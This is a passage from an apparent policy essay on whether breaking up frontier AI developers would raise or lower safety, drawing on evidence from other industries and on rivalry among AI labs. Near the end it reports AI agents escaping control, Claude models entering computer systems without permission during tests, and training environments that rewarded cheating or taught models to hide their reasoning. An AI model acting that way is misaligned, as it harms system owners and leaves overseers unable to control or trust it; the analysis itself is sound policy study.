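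Some proposals would concentrate control further. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department test advanced models and recommend additional measures, possibly including nationalization.

### Who would get the model

If a court splits up an AI developer, both successors can have the whole model, because its weights (the numbers that training produces) are a computer file that can be copied. A factory can go to only one successor. A breakup could therefore immediately create two companies with the same capability and end the original company's lead, even if neither successor could have built the model alone.

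In the worst case, the court would give both halves everything that made the leader capable. The top two developers would then be level, and safety would fall to zero in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. But capability in the model means the ability to win the race to a more powerful AI, which also depends on researchers and computing power, and a court can't copy those.

If both successors held the weights, thieves would also have two targets. If each successor had a 5 percent chance per year of losing the weights to hackers, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. Each successor might also have a smaller security team than the undivided company.

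A court could avoid this by giving the weights to one successor and letting the other use the model through a paid service. The second company would then start without a frontier model of its own, and the split might do little for competition until that company had trained one. A more even split works better as an antitrust remedy, but it also shortens the lead more.

The three main forms of breakup would divide a developer's assets differently:

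| | OpenAI splits in two | Google DeepMind leaves Google | OpenAI or Anthropic leaves a cloud investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Probably a copy for each half | DeepMind keeps them, and Google needs a copy or paid access | The developer keeps them |
| Computing power | Each half takes part of the chips and contracts | Google owns the data centers, and DeepMind rents | The developer rents, perhaps on worse terms |
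| Staff | The court assigns teams, but people can leave | Mostly DeepMind, with some product staff at Google | Unchanged at first |
| Safety team | Divided or rebuilt | DeepMind keeps it, and Google needs another if it trains models | Unchanged at first |
| Extra frontier developers | One | None, or one if Google starts again | None, or one if the investor builds its own models |

### Splitting a developer in two

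A horizontal split leaves each successor with fewer computers but also smaller financial commitments. By Parekh's figures, an equal split of OpenAI would give each half $35 billion in annualized revenue and $375 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Those commitments equal roughly eleven years of revenue, the same ratio as before the split. But the halves would compete for the same customers. If lower prices cut their combined revenue by a fifth, each would have $28 billion in revenue, and its commitments would equal more than thirteen years of revenue.

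A company in that position can either release products sooner to win customers and reassure investors, which intensifies racing, or cancel some of its orders and train smaller models, which slows it. If the court let the successors reduce their purchase commitments as part of the split, they would have less need to hurry. But cloud companies that had built data centers for OpenAI would object, and the chips they took back might go to Anthropic or Google.

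The court would have less control over people than over contracts. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A rival could undo much of the split by hiring one half's leaders. Microsoft did something similar when it hired the leadership of the AI company Inflection and licensed its technology, as did Amazon with Adept and Google with Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026) notes that the Federal Trade Commission investigated these deals but brought no enforcement action. A breakup that ended this way would cause the disruption of a split and then leave a larger company in charge.

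The successors would also find it harder than most competitors to cooperate on safety. A court that had just divided a monopolist would be suspicious of any agreement between the halves, and their lawyers would expect this. A breakup order could address the problem by expressly allowing the two companies to share test results and report accidents to each other.

Brinkema appointed a monitor for the new rules on Google's advertising systems, and a breakup order could use one to check that each half kept its safety team. But an antitrust judge's job is to restore competition, so the judge might doubt that the law allows safety conditions, particularly ones that delay a product.

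### Separating Google DeepMind from Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021 and merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023. Supporters of separation hope that an independent laboratory would face less pressure to ship products that protect Google's search business. It would also have less money without Google's advertising sales, which are nearly $400 billion a year, about five times Anthropic's annualized revenue.

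The usual reply is that a laboratory that must support itself has more reason to race. Google can earn money from AI by slowly improving its search engine, advertising and phones, but an independent DeepMind would have to sell its models or persuade investors that it soon could. Google's record in 2026 gives some support to each side. A company without other income might not have survived Google's seven-month gap between top models, but Google's wealth didn't stop it from following that gap with four releases in seven weeks.

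A greater danger is that Google would build a new AI laboratory. It needs capable models for its products, and after a separation it would still have its chips, its data and perhaps a copy of the weights. It could also rehire some former Google Brain researchers. If Goldstein and Salib are right that matching the best model costs far less after six months, Google could return to the frontier quickly. An order meant as a vertical separation would then have the effect of a horizontal split, with DeepMind and Google's new laboratory racing each other.

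A court could prevent this by barring Google from training frontier models for some years and making it buy them from DeepMind under a long contract. The contract would also answer the objection about whether DeepMind could support itself, because it would have a rich customer from the first day. However, it would restore some of Google's influence. If Google could threaten not to renew, DeepMind might again feel pressure to meet Google's product deadlines.

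DeepMind would also need an owner. Few companies could afford it apart from other technology giants such as Microsoft and Amazon, and selling it to one of them would replace one powerful parent with another. A spin-off would avoid this problem by giving DeepMind's shares to the shareholders of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Both companies would then start with the same owners, who would gain little if one took business from the other. This might restrain competition between them for a while, but the effect would weaken as investors traded their shares.

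### Separating a developer from its cloud provider or investors

Anthropic and OpenAI are independent companies, but they depend on larger ones. By May 2026, Microsoft had invested roughly $13 billion in OpenAI. Amazon had committed up to $8 billion to Anthropic and was its main cloud provider. Google has also invested billions in Anthropic, although the two compete. A court or agency could make such investors sell their shares, give up any say in how the developer operates, or end exclusive cloud contracts.

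This form of breakup doesn't copy the weights or move the safety team, so it has the smallest direct effect on racing. Its indirect effects depend on how the investors used their influence. A cloud company that sells computing power profits when a developer trains larger models, and may push the developer to grow. But the antitrust concern in law professor Prasad Krishnamurthy's Bloomberg Government article is that large technology companies will keep AI developers from disrupting their existing businesses. If that concern is justified, the investors are slowing the frontier developers, and removing them would speed up the race.

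The developer would also have to find replacement funding. Krishnamurthy considers the stock market, which brings pressure for profits, and government funding, which brings political influence. If the developer went public, its new shareholders might be less patient than its previous owners.

An investor forced to sell its stake in an AI developer might become a competitor. Krishnamurthy warns that Microsoft, if barred from investing in OpenAI, might put its resources into its own AI systems. Making Google sell its stake in Anthropic would also slightly strengthen Google's incentive to race. Suppose Google owns a tenth of Anthropic and both want a prize worth 100. If Anthropic wins, Google's shares are worth 10, so beating Anthropic gains Google only 90. Without the shares, Google would gain the full 100. The Justice Department considered making Google sell its AI investments as part of the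 search case, but dropped the idea in March 2025 out of concern for unintended consequences.

Ending only the exclusive terms of a partnership would avoid most of these problems. The investor would keep its money in the developer, and the developer could buy computing power wherever it was available. Better access to chips could still make the developer faster.

### The case for a breakup

Some supporters want a breakup because they expect it to slow AI development. A smaller company has less money and fewer chips, so it takes longer to train its next model. But in Gan's model, halving a developer's computing power delays it by only about four months, and the developer can recover most of that time in ways that leave its customers worse off.

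Many antitrust scholars want breakups for the opposite reason. They expect competition to speed up innovation, and Krishnamurthy cites a long-standing view among economists that innovation benefits from divided technical leadership. Both groups might be right, but about different periods. A breakup could slow a developer for a year while it divides its contracts and teams, then speed up the industry once the successors are running. People who want a breakup to slow AI need the slowdown to last through the most dangerous period, but no court could time a four-year lawsuit that precisely.

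Others support a breakup because a dominant company can use its money and importance to defeat regulation. Announcing the superintelligence bill, Sanders said "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules", as Stan reports. Economic theory offers some support: a company that earns 60 percent of an industry's profits gets 60 percent of the benefit when it defeats a costly rule, so it may pay for the whole campaign alone. After a split, each half gets 30 percent and would rather someone else paid. If defeating the rule is worth $10 billion to the industry and the campaign costs $4 billion, the undivided company gains $2 billion by paying, while either half would lose $1 billion.

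Companies can get around this by sharing the cost through a trade association. And in 2026 President Trump resisted calls for greater oversight while the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were asking for it, according to Cappelletti. Their requests may have been partly self-interested, as Ferguson suspected, but they make it hard to blame the lack of a common rule mainly on the developers' political power. A breakup also would not change the president's mind.

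The most serious argument for a breakup is that no single company should control a technology everyone depends on. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, compares AI with railroads, electricity and the internet, and objects that a few private companies now decide who may work at its frontier. Konwinski cites a policy under which Anthropic could secretly worsen a product's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have had the power to make such decisions, because "good intentions are not a governance system." On this view, even a careful dominant developer is dangerous, since nobody outside it can ensure it stays careful.

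A breakup would only partly answer this objection, because turning three leading developers into four would still leave the frontier with a handful of private companies. Konwinski instead proposes a research commons, funded by government and philanthropy, where scientists could study advanced AI without joining one of them. Konwinski doesn't expect the commons to match the largest laboratories' budgets, so it might add outside scrutiny without adding another frontier developer.

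The case for a breakup is much stronger against a company with a long lead. A developer a year ahead of everyone else might gain enough economic or military power to escape control by any government, while one with close rivals probably couldn't. But a long lead also gives a developer time for safety testing, and a breakup can't remove the danger without reducing that time.

If the first company to reach some level of AI would gain permanent control, a breakup beforehand might only change which company wins. The breakup would help if it kept competitors so close that none could get far ahead, or if it kept a particularly dangerous company from winning. But it would also intensify the race, because companies would take more risk for permanent control than for a temporary lead.

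Suppose a breakup raises the probability of catastrophe by a and lowers the probability that one company gains lasting control by b. If lasting control by one company is a fraction h as bad as a catastrophe, the breakup does more good than harm when

b × h > a

In Gan's illustrative figures, going from three developers to four raises the probability of catastrophe by about 6 percentage points. If a lasting takeover is half as bad as a catastrophe, the breakup has to lower the probability of a takeover by more than 12 points to be justified. Going from one developer to two adds 47 points, so the breakup would have to lower that probability by more than 94 points, which is possible only if a takeover was otherwise almost certain. But Gan assumes that a single developer takes the full danger into account. Breaking up a reckless monopolist would reduce caution less, so a much smaller reduction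 in the chance of a takeover could justify it.

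## What competition and breakups did to safety in lawful industries

Gan's figures for AI races are illustrative, but studies of lawful industries use real measurements. Companies in these industries answer to courts, regulators and customers, as AI developers do, so they may be a better guide than drug cartels to how a company behaves when it gains a rival. Breakups are rare, so most of the studies look at competition in general, and none can measure the risk of a catastrophe.

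### Where competition lowered care

New York State requires emissions tests for cars, which private garages carry out. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. The driver then avoids a repair bill and the garage keeps a customer who may spend $2,000 a year on servicing, while people nearby breathe the exhaust.

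*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. It compared garages' pass rates by how many other garages were within 0.2 miles. Each additional neighbor raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points in the simplest comparison, and by 0.09 points after adjustment for location and each car's make, model, age and mileage. Since only 7 percent of cars fail, this means that for each additional neighbor, garages passed roughly one in every hundred cars they would otherwise have failed.

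The effect is small, but rivalry seems to cause it. The data include 442 garages that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages. Pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners rarely shop around, did not rise either. Garages in their first year of testing reacted about four times as strongly to a nearby rival as established ones. Many of these new garages were struggling to survive, since 40 percent of new garages stopped testing within a year.

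The first rival had the largest effect, about three times the average, but pass rates kept rising until a garage had about six rivals. Splitting one of today's three leading AI developers would give each company three close rivals instead of two. If AI followed the same pattern, the extra rival would still make developers less careful, but its effect would be smaller than the first rival's.

Credit ratings show a larger effect. A rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its debts. The company pays for the rating and wants a high one, while the investors who rely on it read it for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007.

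*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares how the two older agencies responded in industries where Fitch grew at different rates. When Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step better. The figure fell to one in nine when the study followed the same companies over time and adjusted for changes in their finances.

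The ratings also became less informative. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated "investment grade", the safer category. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn think the cause is reputation. An agency has a reason to disappoint a paying client today if a reputation for honesty will bring it profits for many years. A new competitor reduces those future profits, which weakens that reason.

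It is disputed whether Fitch's growth caused the change. Fitch might have expanded most in industries where defaults were becoming harder to predict, but Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew most. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) later reexamined the question, contrasting their view with the view that agencies won't risk their reputations by inflating ratings.

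The effect may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* studied government credit ratings from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, another agency, did.

Garages and rating agencies cut corners to please customers. Scientists who work out the shapes of proteins have no customers, but most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first, so their work is more like a race to build a new AI model. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied these scientists through the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores the quality of each structure on objective measures, such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect.

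Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60 percent more likely to end up in a race between teams than projects at the 10th. Scientists finished the more promising projects more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

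Hill and Stein tested whether work on promising proteins is of lower quality simply because those proteins are harder to study. They looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to map many kinds of protein and who care less about publishing first. These groups would face the same technical difficulties, but the quality of their work fell less as a protein's promise rose. In a separate survey experiment, scientists told to imagine strong competition also said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

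The 60 percent increase is only 4 percentage points, so about nine in ten of the promising projects had no rival team. Much of the rushing was probably a response to possible rivals, because teams in this field can't see one another's progress. AI developers likewise can't see one another's private models.

Other scientists later repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate the cost at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971, which is wasteful but, unlike an AI catastrophe, reversible.

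### Nuclear plants under new owners

Around 2000, regulated utilities sold about half of U.S. commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

The sales also gave owners a stronger reason to avoid accidents. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, so a utility lost relatively little when a reactor shut down. An independent owner sells electricity at the market price and earns nothing from a reactor while it is off. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to run. Each day offline then costs the owner $720,000 (1,000 × 24 × $30), and a three-month shutdown costs about $65 million before repairs.

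*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, before and after the sales, and finds that safety improved at the sold reactors. They had fewer fires, fewer unplanned changes in power and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity, which one might expect to cause more incidents. But such incidents are rare, so the estimates are imprecise.

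Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several problems with the data and methods in earlier research. After the corrections, the estimated drop in unplanned emergency shutdowns was much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they used only the years before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Together, the two studies provide little evidence that the sales made reactors more dangerous and only weak evidence that the sales made them safer.

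In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) names several conditions for the result. The owner's incentive to operate safely depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, because an owner could otherwise keep a faulty reactor running and collect the income. The incentive is also weaker at a plant that will soon close for good, because the owner has few future profits to lose. The law limits what an owner must pay after a catastrophic accident, so even the owner of a profitable plant has too little reason to prevent one. Minor incidents probably rise and fall with the risk of a disaster, but nobody can measure that risk directly.

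The reactor owners also differed from AI developers in that they weren't racing. An owner who skipped an inspection could not use the time saved to take the whole electricity market or gain a permanent lead. The sales changed how much owners lost from an accident, but added no reward for moving first. They therefore show that a profit-seeking company can be careful, but not that it stays careful when a rival is about to overtake it.

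### Why studies of banks disagree

Governments began to loosen limits on competition between banks in the late 1970s. VoxEU's *Bank competition and stability* notes that systemic banking crises then became more common and that greater competition may have contributed. Economists have studied the connection ever since and still disagree about it.

There are good theoretical arguments on both sides. One resembles the reputation argument about rating agencies. Suppose a bank can make a risky set of loans that has a 90 percent chance of earning an extra $10 million and a 10 percent chance of bankrupting it. If the bank's future profits are worth V, the gamble pays when

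0.9 × $10 million > 0.1 × V, or V < $90 million

A bank with future profits worth $120 million will refuse a gamble that it would accept if new competitors cut that value to $60 million. Deposit insurance makes the problem worse, because depositors who know that the government will repay them have no reason to leave a reckless bank.

The opposite argument is that more competition would make banks' loans safer by lowering interest rates. A bank with little competition charges more interest, and a business that owes more interest may have to take bigger risks to repay it.

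*Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová, 2015) collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and recorded 35 features of how researchers produced them. The estimates depended systematically on how each study defined competition and stability, and on its data, its statistical method and the other factors it controlled for.

Definitions could matter so much because studies can measure the same thing in different ways. One study might measure competition by the number of banks and another by how far banks can raise prices above costs. These measures can disagree, since three large banks can compete fiercely while twenty small ones each dominate a town. Stability is just as hard to define. A bank with market power might have more bad loans but also more capital to absorb the losses, so it would look risky judged by its loans and safe judged by its capital.

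Research on AI developers could have the same problem. After a breakup, each successor might spend less time testing its models but also build less capable, and so less dangerous, ones. Safety would appear to have fallen if researchers counted weeks of testing, but might appear to have improved if they counted serious incidents. Researchers who want to learn from a future breakup should choose their measures before it happens.

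### What breakups did to the pace of innovation

Research on past corporate breakups has concentrated on innovation. The best-studied case is the Bell System, which held more than 85 percent of both local and long-distance telephone service in the United States and made most of the country's telephone equipment. Competitors complained that Bell wouldn't connect them to its local networks, which they needed to reach customers. The government sued in 1974, and Bell's parent company, AT&T, settled in 1982. On January 1, 1984, AT&T's local telephone companies became seven independent businesses. AT&T kept the long-distance service, the equipment maker Western Electric and Bell Laboratories.

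This was mainly a vertical separation. The seven local companies served different regions, so they didn't compete much with one another. But they could now buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, and the number of companies making telephone equipment grew from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in technologies where Bell had been active with those in similar technologies where it had not. After the breakup, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than expected from the comparison, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 percent. Bell's own patents fell by about 24 percent, but outsiders more than made up for the decline, and Bell produced as many important inventions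 as before. Research spending in the industry also jumped, so companies probably weren't just patenting more of the same work.

Watzinger and Schnitzer found that oil-related patents rose by a similar amount, 15 percent, after the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil. Standard Oil had used its control of oil transportation to shut out competitors, much as Bell used its local networks.

IG Farben, once the largest chemical company in the world, is a closer match for a horizontal split. In 1952 the Allies divided it into BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and about a dozen smaller businesses because of its crimes and its part in the German war effort. Because market conditions did not prompt the breakup, its effects are easier to isolate. *Competition and Innovation* (Poege, 2022) found that patenting rose strongly and persistently in the technologies where the breakup had most reduced concentration. Most of the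 increase came from other German companies, but IG Farben's successors also filed more patents than before. Average patent quality fell immediately after the breakup but recovered within a few years.

An economist would normally count all of this as success, but it counts against a breakup if the main worry is speed. If a breakup made AI progress 19 percent faster, the 18-month takeoff in Gan's example would last about 15 months. Safety researchers could learn as much in those 15 months as they would have in 18 if their own work also became 19 percent faster. But legislatures, courts and outside inspectors would have about three months less, and faster innovation by companies doesn't speed up their work.

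Patents are also a poor measure of dangerous progress because some inventions make a technology safer. A breakup could help by encouraging different approaches. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that inventors worked on about 9 percent more kinds of telecommunications technology after Bell's breakup, and Poege found that IG Farben's successors specialized. If several AI developers tried different designs, one might find a design that is easier to control. But the other designs would still exist, and inspectors would have to understand all of them.

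The extra innovation after Bell's breakup came from capable competitors that Bell had been keeping out. In AI, the main obstacles to joining the leaders are the costs of chips and research, which a horizontal split would not lower. Computing power is the nearest equivalent to Bell's local networks, so an order requiring a large cloud company to supply every developer on equal terms could bring in far more new competition than dividing OpenAI would. Even a vertical separation could therefore speed up the whole industry if it opened a bottleneck.

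### What decides the effect, and where AI stands

Whether competition lowers care seems to depend on three factors: whether buyers can see quality and want it, whether the company bears the cost of failure, and whether a regulator inspects. The industries compare as follows.

| Industry | Can buyers see quality? | Does the company bear the cost of failure? | Does anyone inspect? | Effect on care |
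|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Drivers see the result but want leniency | Rarely, since the pollution harms others | Yes, but mechanics could cheat on older cars | Fell slightly |
| Credit ratings | Investors find out years later | Only through its reputation | Little checking of accuracy | Probably fell |
| Protein structures | Yes, but credit goes to the first team | Little, since other teams redo the work | The archive scores quality but can't delay publication | Fell |
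| Nuclear reactors | No, the electricity is identical | Yes for a shutdown, only partly for a catastrophe | Yes, and the regulator can close a plant | Did not clearly fall |

Whether outsiders can see quality seems to matter least. Scientists rushed their work on protein structures even though anyone can look up a structure's quality. The reactors' new owners were careful, although customers can't judge a plant's safety from the electricity it supplies. Four industries are too few to prove this, but they suggest that who bears the losses from a failure and who can stop the work matter more.

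Customers can quickly judge an AI model's speed, price and usefulness, but not how thoroughly its developer tested it or how well the developer protects it from theft. They do notice when a model gives wrong answers or leaks their data, so competition may well improve those kinds of safety. It offers much less protection against rare disasters that mostly harm people other than the customers.

Outside auditors could tell buyers more, but they might behave like rating agencies if developers choose and pay them. An auditor that failed a model would risk losing the client to a more lenient competitor. Hong and Kacperczyk found that competition had good effects among stock analysts, whom Becker and Milbourn contrast with rating agencies. Analysts earn their income from the investors who use their forecasts, and events soon show whether a forecast was right. A developer's customers, insurers or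 government could similarly pay for safety audits, but changing who pays would not make evidence about rare disasters arrive sooner.

By Parekh's figures, Anthropic earns about $220 million a day. If a regulator could take an unsafe model off the market, Anthropic would have the same kind of financial incentive for safety as a reactor owner, but a much larger one. That incentive would not extend to a global catastrophe, because no company could pay for most of the damage.

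A horizontal split could weaken the incentive further. In the bank example, a company with $120 million of future profits refuses the gamble. If a court splits it into two companies with $60 million of future profits each, and each can still win $10 million by gambling, both will gamble. If the prize also falls by half, to $5 million, the gamble pays only when future profits are below $45 million, so both refuse. The result depends on whether a smaller developer can still win as much by moving first. It probably can in a contest for leadership of the whole AI market.

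AI differs from nuclear power most in who inspects it. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down. No US agency has comparable powers over frontier models, and the White House Accord leaves developers to arrange their own audits.

In the New York data, a stricter rule seems to have removed the effect of competition on pass rates. A mechanic can help a faulty car pass by erasing the fault codes in its computer, but this leaves some of the car's self-checks incomplete until someone has driven it for a while. The state allowed two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, which made this harder. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones, even though the garages had the same competitors in both cases.

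Ordinary enforcement did not eliminate the effect of competition. In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits, suspended 109 garages' licenses and revoked 66, but Bennett and colleagues still found the effect in data that include that year. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fierce competition among carmakers to more cheating on emissions. Companies can prepare for a test they know in advance, as Volkswagen did by installing devices that recognized a laboratory test and made the car behave differently. An AI developer could similarly train a model to pass a published set of safety tests without making it safer elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore need tests that developers hadn't seen and access to models already in use.

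## What rivalry has done to safety at AI developers so far

Several rival AI developers have formed without a court-ordered breakup. Some founders wanted to challenge a company they feared, and others left one developer to start another. These companies' emails, safety policies and paused training runs show how developers treat safety when they have close competitors.

### How one laboratory became several

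OpenAI was founded in response to fears of a monopoly. In May 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI and that, if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." In the email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman suggested a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world and pay its staff as a startup would. A year later, Musk wrote that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", according to Tom's Hardware.

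Rivalry with Google affected OpenAI's fundraising from the start. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion because the smaller figure would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending," according to emails that OpenAI published (Fortune, 2024). Altman testified in May 2026 that by the time Musk left in 2018, Musk had lost faith that OpenAI could be a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

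The emails are good evidence of the founders' motives, but they can't show whether OpenAI made AI arrive sooner. *Competition*, an unsigned Frontier Voices compilation of statements by AI leaders, quotes Altman as saying that Google was "way out of it" after OpenAI released ChatGPT and calling Google's later comeback "quite impressive". ChatGPT plausibly made Google hurry, but nobody knows how fast Google would have moved without it.

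Founding a second laboratory also didn't end the fear that one person would control AI. By 2017, OpenAI's executives worried that Musk himself "could become a dictator", according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026).

Seven former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). One of them, Dario Amodei, has said he wasn't convinced that OpenAI had "a real and serious conviction" about safety. Anthropic's effect on safety practice is better documented than OpenAI's. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to add stricter safeguards once its models reached certain levels of dangerous ability. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that such frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California,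 New York and the European Union.

Anthropic has an interest in claiming credit for this, and the British government was also asking AI companies to publish safety policies in the fall of 2023. Still, the order of events fits the idea that a rival can raise standards by going first.

Anthropic's effect on the pace of AI development is mostly conjecture. Anthropic is now one of the leading developers, so OpenAI has a close competitor it would otherwise lack. But if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, their work would have improved its models, and OpenAI might have moved faster, with less reason to worry about competitors behind it.

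Even less is known about the effects of the later spin-offs. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build safe superhuman AI without commercial pressure. Mira Murati, another former OpenAI leader, founded Thinking Machines Lab, whose first product lets researchers adapt open models such as Meta's Llama. Musk started xAI, which competes directly with OpenAI. There is no good evidence that any of them changed how carefully other developers test their models. They may have slowed OpenAI by hiring its staff, or sped up the industry by attracting more investment.

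### Competitors in the safety policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the tests and safeguards it requires for dangerous models. In April 2025 the company added that it "may adjust" these requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". The company said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

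This reasoning makes some sense for deliberate misuse. A criminal who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model refuses least, so OpenAI's strict safeguards prevent less harm once a lax model is available. But it fails for accidents. If OpenAI's own model could escape control, a competitor's careless release would not make that model safer, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add a second danger.

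OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced ever using the clause. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Anthropic's policy changed more. In the original version, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment, whatever other companies did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced that version on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem" and argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic still lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

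In a post the same day, Anthropic gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

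Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, nevertheless cited competition, telling TIME that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said Anthropic had shifted into "triage mode" and warned that danger could grow gradually without any single event raising the alarm.

This is the clearest documented case of competition weakening a safety promise at a frontier developer, but it is weaker evidence that competition made Anthropic's conduct less safe. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it loosened the promise before a competitor had forced it to choose. A company that finds a promise too burdensome also has a reason to blame its competitors.

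The new policy makes some of Anthropic's caution depend on its competitive position:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model that no competitor will soon match | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |
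| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To try hard to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's policy says the delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead," so breaking up the company while it had a long lead could end the first promise. The model by Armstrong and colleagues has the same link between lead and safety, but here a developer has written it into its own policy.

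The second promise gets weaker as the number of competitors grows, because it depends on all of them having strong safety measures. Suppose each competitor independently has an 80 percent chance of having them. The chance that at least one doesn't, which is roughly what would trigger OpenAI's clause, is 36 percent with two competitors and 49 percent with three.

Neither promise is binding, however. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a lead, and it revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times between February and July 2026. The July version still has an appendix on competitors.

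### The training pauses of 2026

If rivalry simply pushed every developer toward less safety, we wouldn't expect the two leading companies to stop training voluntarily. Both did so in 2026, though only in part:

| Company | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the environments in which its models practice tasks | About a month, starting in April |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, disclosed on August 18 |
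| Anthropic | Higher-risk practice environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, disclosed on August 31 |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 |

Anthropic's April freeze came before the summer's incidents. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been creating practice environments "faster than our systems could vet them". Some environments rewarded cheating, and a few training runs had accidentally graded the model's private reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

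The freeze is evidence for both sides. Anthropic gave up a month of changes and much of its product work to fix the problem, but the problem existed because its development had moved faster than its safety checks. Competition may have been the reason, although Anthropic doesn't say so.

The August pauses followed real harm. The victims of OpenAI's escaped agents in July included the AI company Hugging Face. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission during tests.

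OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone now uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen measures that took less time and computing power.

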